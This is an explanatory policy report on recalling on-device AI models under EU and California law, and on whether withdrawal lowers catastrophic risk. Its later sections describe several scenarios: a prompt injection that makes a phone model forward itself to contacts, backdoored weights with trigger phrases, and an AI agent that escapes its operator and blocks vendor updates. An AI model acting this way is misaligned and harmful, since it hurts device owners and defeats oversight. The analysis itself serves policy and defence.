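Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. Although this is called a "request", a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't separately define the recall of a model, so the Commission would presumably use the definition for AI systems.

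Some on-device models are probably large enough to count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10²³ training operations as a rough threshold for models that generate language. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. A 3-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens, and developers of small models now often use more than that. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and imposes stricter duties. The same model would need about 560 trillion tokens to reach that level.

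The Commission could therefore have power over a typical on-device model even if it does not consider the model a systemic risk. It can act if the provider breaks the basic duties for general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, but it probably would not recall a model from millions of phones because documentation was missing.

### Product safety and security updates

For a summariser that gives dangerous medical information, ordinary product safety law may be more useful than the AI Act. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires manufacturers to act immediately if they have reason to believe that their consumer product is dangerous. They must correct, withdraw or recall it, and warn consumers and the authorities. The Regulation clearly covers phones, but it is less certain whether it covers a free browser.

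Liability gives companies another reason to act. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company that can send updates may also be liable for failing to send one that was needed for safety. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

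The Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from 11 December 2027, sets security rules for products that contain software. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, manufacturers must turn them on by default, but they must also give users a clear and easy way to opt out and let them postpone updates temporarily. The law therefore lets some users refuse a vendor's correction if it is a security update.

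Many corrections to AI models wouldn't count as security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act, which is about weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A model that follows hidden instructions in an email has such a weakness, while one that sometimes drops the word "not" is just unreliable. Manufacturers must also keep security updates separate from feature updates where technically feasible, which could make it harder to bundle the removal of a summariser with an urgent security fix.

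### California's vetoed shutdown rule

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and any versions derived from it, but only where the developer controlled them.

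The bill's author, Scott Wiener, added the limit after open-source developers objected that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers. The rule would not have covered a student's saved copy. A system model on a phone is harder to classify, because the vendor can replace the weights remotely but the phone belongs to someone else.

Today's on-device models would have been too small for this question to matter. SB 1047 mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. By the same formula, a 3-billion-parameter model would need about 5,600 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Article 93 of the AI Act covers much smaller models and lets the Commission request a recall, but it doesn't require developers to build a shutdown mechanism in advance.

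California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require a shutdown capability.

### The same summariser in Germany and California

Suppose a phone maker advertises that its new phone can summarise messages. One person buys the phone in Munich for €800 and another buys it in San Francisco for $800. Both buy from independent shops in February 2026. In December, the maker discovers that the summariser drops the word "not" from pharmacists' warnings. The maker removes the feature through an update, explains why, and has no plans to bring it back.

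The Munich buyer should go to the shop first. If sales law applies, the buyer can claim that the phone lacks an advertised feature, and the two-year period hasn't ended. Removing the summariser for safety probably doesn't defeat the claim, because a summariser that reversed medical warnings was already defective before the update.

The shop can't repair the phone unless the maker produces a safe summariser, and a replacement phone would have the same problem. The buyer could therefore ask for part of the price back:

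reduction = price paid × (1 − value without the summariser ÷ value with it)

If the phone was worth €900 with the summariser and €870 without it, the reduction on a price of €800 would be about €27. The buyer could return the phone for a full refund only if the loss was more than minor. The shop would have to prove that it was minor, which may not be difficult if everything else on the phone works. The shop could then try to recover its costs from the companies that supplied the phone.

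If a court instead treated the summariser as separate digital content, the maker, or whoever supplied it, would have to satisfy Article 19. The buyer could end the contract for the summariser but might get little money, because the summariser had no price of its own.

The San Francisco buyer has a weaker case. Unlike the new Siri, the summariser existed when the buyer bought the phone and worked, imperfectly, for ten months. A false advertising claim would be much stronger if internal records showed that the maker knew about the dangerous errors when it ran the advertisements. California also gives buyers an implied warranty that a product is fit for ordinary use. The warranty lasts no more than a year, and a phone that still makes calls and displays messages probably meets it.

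A claim of unauthorised access would probably fail because the buyer agreed to updates in the licence. The buyer's best hope might be a class action that ends in a settlement. The Siri buyers may receive more than the €27 in the German example, but the hearing on final approval will come nearly two years after the first lawsuit.

Under the Sale of Goods Directive, the Munich buyer could also refuse the update and keep the faulty summariser. But if the shop had told the buyer about the update and the consequences of not installing it, the buyer couldn't later hold the shop responsible for faults the update would have fixed.

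## Whether withdrawing on-device models reduces catastrophic risk

A catastrophe is an event such as an attack that kills thousands or cuts off a country's electricity. This is much larger than the harm from a summariser that drops the word "not", which could injure people one at a time. The main fears at this scale are that AI will help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or that an AI system will act outside anyone's control.

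It is disputable whether withdrawing models from phones and laptops would reduce catastrophic risk. Today's system models may be too weak to pose such a risk, though small models are improving quickly. Withdrawal may also miss the people it is most important to stop, and the channels used to withdraw models could themselves do great damage.

### Small models and data centres

The argument for treating withdrawal as a minor issue is that on-device models are small. This is an inference from test results, not the stated view of a named author. A typical system model has about three billion parameters, while the most capable AI systems run in data centres. If a data-centre system proves dangerous, its developer can block all users' access at the server without changing anything on their phones.

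*Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, describes tests of models that fit in 8 GB of memory. These tests had to differ from the ones it sets for the largest models, because small models rarely finish long, multi-step tasks. Breaking into a company's network is also a long, multi-step task. The small models also did poorly on factual knowledge. The best of those measured on an iPhone got 15 per cent of the answers right in one test, so anyone who relied on it for specialist advice would have to check nearly everything.

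The harm from ordinary faults is also limited because it doesn't build on itself. Suppose 100 million people each receive one warning a month from a pharmacist, and the on-device summariser reverses one in 10,000. The resulting 10,000 reversed warnings a month are a good reason to withdraw the model, but one person's bad summary doesn't cause another's.

This reasoning assumes that small models will stay weak. It is also less convincing if an app lets the model act, for example by sending messages or making payments, because millions of identical copies could then do the same harmful thing on the same day, even though no single copy is very capable.

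### How soon capability reaches laptops and phones

If dangerous abilities appear first in data-centre models and later in models that fit on a phone, vendors may eventually have urgent reasons to withdraw a system model. Several organisations have estimated how long this delay lasts, but the conclusion that vendors may have reason to withdraw models is an inference.

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that anyone with one top gaming graphics card could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 and had 32 GB of memory. Epoch AI calculated the largest model that would fit:

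memory needed = weights + working memory for the conversation + overhead

A model with 40 billion parameters takes about 22 GB at 4-bit precision. A conversation of about 8,000 tokens needs another 7 GB and overhead adds about 2 GB, so together they nearly fill the card. Epoch AI drew one trend line through the scores of the best open-weight models under this limit and another through those of the best models of any kind, then measured the average time between the lines.

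The delay was 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests, about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months when people chose which model's answer they preferred. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real delay may be longer. None of the four measures directly tests whether a model could help with an attack.

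Phones have much less memory than gaming computers, and there is less evidence about how quickly the models they can run catch up with leading models. The investor Tunguz counted 23 months between GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model from May 2024, and a version of Google's Gemma 4 that matched it and could run on a phone. His comparison uses a single test of short programming problems.

Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, suggest a similar lag. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 75 per cent, according to Epoch AI. In August 2026, Qwen3.5 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, scored 79 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis. On this test, models that run on phones therefore caught up with o1 within about 21 months, although the two scores come from different testers.

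Models for laptops have also improved recently. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) announced an open-weight model on 20 November that completed 48.2 per cent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. According to the developer, no other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters did better. Xataka's *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor* says the model still cannot compete with the leading closed models.

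Four days later, PrismML released a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 5.9 GB, according to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (2026). Each weight can have only three values, so storing it takes about 1.6 bits. In a demonstration, the model worked offline, using software tools 180 times to find a bug, fix it and test the fix. One demonstration proves little about reliability, but it weakens the claim that a model of this file size can't complete long tasks.

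| Model | Memory | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.3 GB | iPhone 17 Pro |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.9 GB | iPhone 17 Pro, with little room left for other apps |
| Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B | 5.9 GB for the weights | Laptops, and perhaps some recent phones |
| Inkling 2 Mini | About 20 GB | Computers with 32 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | Not published | Two Mac Studio desktops working together |

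The last model in the table is Meta's. When it came out in October, Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model, according to Vanguard's *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Running such a model at home requires expensive equipment.

People or app developers choose to install all five models, and a platform's withdrawal doesn't normally affect user-installed copies. A short delay therefore makes withdrawal more valuable only if system models improve at a similar pace. Apple's move from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 20-billion-parameter one on its best devices suggests they might. If they don't, most of the dangerous ability on consumer devices will be in copies that Google, Apple and Microsoft can't withdraw.

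### The gap on cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured one dangerous capability, cyber, more directly. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on them as two closed models released four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker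 evidence because it has only a few simulated networks, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected real network would have.

These open-weight models are far too large for most consumer devices. The AI researcher Raschka puts GLM-5.2 in the same general size class as a 975-billion-parameter model. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 975 billion parameters needs about 490 GB of memory, roughly 15 times what a 32 GB laptop has. AISI's gap therefore applies to what someone can run on powerful servers, including rented ones.

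Ahmad Osman forecast that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 will fit on one 32 GB graphics card by late 2027, and called this conservative, according to a write-up of his talk in AI Engineer (2026). If he is right, and if the forecast holds for cyber skills, a gaming computer will then be able to do roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 could do in February 2026, nearly two years earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of a 6 to 12 month delay would put this between August 2026 and February 2027. Osman's later date is only a forecast, but it may be the better guide to long cyber tasks because Epoch AI measured general knowledge and reasoning.

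Broader comparisons of open and closed models give gaps close to AISI's. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows that its estimate the previous October was about three months. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* reports that the hosting site Hugging Face put the gap at two to five months in autumn 2026.

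The gap in cyber capability between open-weight and closed models may have widened since July. Two closed models had made unusually large advances in April, and AISI cautioned that its results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks.

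### People who keep a copy

The more dangerous a model is, the more a vendor will want to withdraw it and the more reason a malicious person has to keep it. AISI makes this argument about open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights can never again withdraw it, monitor its use or ban a user, and other people can remove the model's safety training.

Withdrawal has a similar limit when users can copy a system model's files. Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million copies belong to people who plan to misuse them. The vendor could withdraw 90 million copies and still miss all 1,000, because those people would have disconnected their computers or saved the weights elsewhere. The share of copies withdrawn can therefore be a poor measure of how much risk the vendor has removed.

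People who plan ahead and know how to run a model themselves could keep using a copy after the vendor withdraws it. Withdrawal is more likely to stop people who act on impulse or have little technical skill. Bengio and colleagues noted that taking down an openly published model deters many casual users, and switching off a built-in model could do the same. A vendor might also encrypt the weights so that copies are unusable unless someone extracts the key.

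The permanence of open weights also has benefits. AISI points out that people can rely on an open-weight model because its provider can't change or discontinue it. If a vendor could delete every dangerous copy of a model, it could also delete a copy that a hospital depended on.

### The update channel as a danger

A channel that can withdraw a model could also deliver malicious software. Anyone who controls it, lawfully or by breaking in, can within hours change how a vast number of devices behave. The CrowdStrike fault showed that even a mistake can disable millions of computers. The case against relying on such channels is based on analysis, but past attacks support it.

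In June 2017, attackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used its updates to spread NotPetya, which destroyed data on computers in many countries. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had inserted spying code into SolarWinds' network management software before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised software, and checking the signature wouldn't have exposed the tampering because the signature was genuine.

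Tampering with a model could be harder to notice than tampering with code, which a programmer can read. Nobody can predict everything a model will do by reading its billions of weights. An attacker might train a model to behave normally unless its input contains a particular name or phrase, and such a model could pass the vendor's usual tests.

The vendor could also misuse the channel, or a government could order the vendor to do so. Google can already limit a Chrome flag to one country. A government that disliked what an on-device model told people about an election might demand that Google disable the model in its country, and the technical steps would be the same as for a safety withdrawal.

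On the other hand, the channels used to withdraw models also carry security fixes. Removing the channels would almost certainly be worse, because attackers could keep using old weaknesses in browsers and operating systems. The ability to withdraw a model also adds little to a company's existing power, since Google can already replace all of Chrome and Microsoft can replace most of Windows.

The objection is stronger against new channels. A law requiring every local model app to accept a remote shutdown command would create a channel where none exists now. Some of those apps come from one or two volunteers, who would then have to protect a signing key from criminals and governments.

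If a channel can only turn models off, an attacker who takes it over can disrupt people's work or disable Chrome's local scam detection, but can't install anything. Vendors can also require several employees to approve each release, and can publish a record of every package so that outsiders have a chance of spotting one sent to only a few people.

### A flaw shared by every copy

Three invented scenarios show how much these arguments depend on the type of danger. They use the earlier example of 100 million copies.

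Suppose a phone's system model can read messages and send replies, and someone discovers that hidden text in a message makes the model follow the sender's instructions. The sender can then have the model forward the message to the user's contacts, so the attack spreads by itself. Every phone with that version of the model is vulnerable.

The vendor sends a flag that switches the feature off. This protects 47 million phones within a day and 90 million within a month. The corrected model is a much larger download and can follow later.

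Even the flag could be too slow. If the number of affected phones doubled every hour, it would grow from one to 100 million in about 27 hours. A real attack would slow down as it ran out of new people to reach, but the vendor would also need time to notice it and find the cause.

Offline phones are less of a problem here than usual because they can't receive the message either. But when they reconnect, the message might arrive before the flag takes effect.

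In the first hours, the companies that carry the messages could do more than the phone's vendor, because blocking the hidden text on their servers would protect every customer at once, including those whose phones never receive the flag. End-to-end encryption would prevent this, because the companies couldn't read the messages. Attackers could also reword the text to get past a filter, so withdrawing the model would probably do more over a month.

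A simple precaution taken before release, having the phone ask the user to approve each message before the model sends it, could do more than either. The attack would then spread much more slowly, even before anyone discovered the flaw.

### Deliberate misuse of a copied model

A group could save a capable model on a computer kept offline, remove its safety training and use it to help plan a cyberattack. Withdrawing the model would not affect that copy, whether the withdrawal took a day or a month.

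Taking down the official download could still stop some other people from getting the model on the first day. This benefit would probably shrink over the month as people posted copies elsewhere.

Other measures reduce catastrophic risk much more than withdrawing a model does. Before release, the developer can test the model for dangerous abilities and decide not to publish the weights. It can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, which makes the model less useful to an attacker, even one who has removed its safety training. After release, people can protect likely targets, for example by repairing vulnerable software, and companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences.

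AISI treats the delay between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. The patching curve from *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, described earlier, gives a rough estimate of how much they could do in that time. If a closed model found a weakness and its developer arranged a fix the same day, 57 per cent of computers would have the fix after four months and 77 per cent after seven. With the older gap of 6 to 10 months, the figures would have been 72 and 88 per cent. Some computers never get a fix, so the real figures could be lower, but shortening the gap by a few months could still leave many more computers exposed. Faster patching would help against any attacker, whether or not they have a copied model.

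### An AI agent that spreads to consumer devices

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. If one escapes its operator's control and starts running programs on other people's laptops and phones, what withdrawal can achieve depends on where the agent's model runs.

The model might run in a data centre and send commands to small programs on people's devices. The data centre's owner could then stop it within minutes of finding it. Withdrawing system models from phones and laptops would not help, whether it took a day or a month.

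The agent might instead bring its own model. A model like Inkling 2 Mini needs about 20 GB of memory, which rules out phones and many laptops. Sending 20 GB to one other computer would take more than two hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. Platform vendors' withdrawal instructions wouldn't cover this model, because the vendors didn't supply it. A security update could close the weakness that let the agent in, and antivirus software could look for the agent's files.

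Withdrawal would help most if the agent used the system model already on each device. A flag could withdraw that model from at most 47 per cent of devices within a day and 90 per cent within a month. But an agent with administrator rights could block the vendor's server, much as RemoveMacAI blocks Apple's model downloads. Many of the devices where the agent was active would then miss the flag.

The flag would also switch off the feature on devices without the agent. If the agent were on 10,000 of the 100 million devices, 9,999 of every 10,000 devices that lost the feature would not have had the agent. Internet providers could respond more precisely by disconnecting the affected computers or blocking the servers that the agent used. This would work even on a computer where the agent had stopped all updates.
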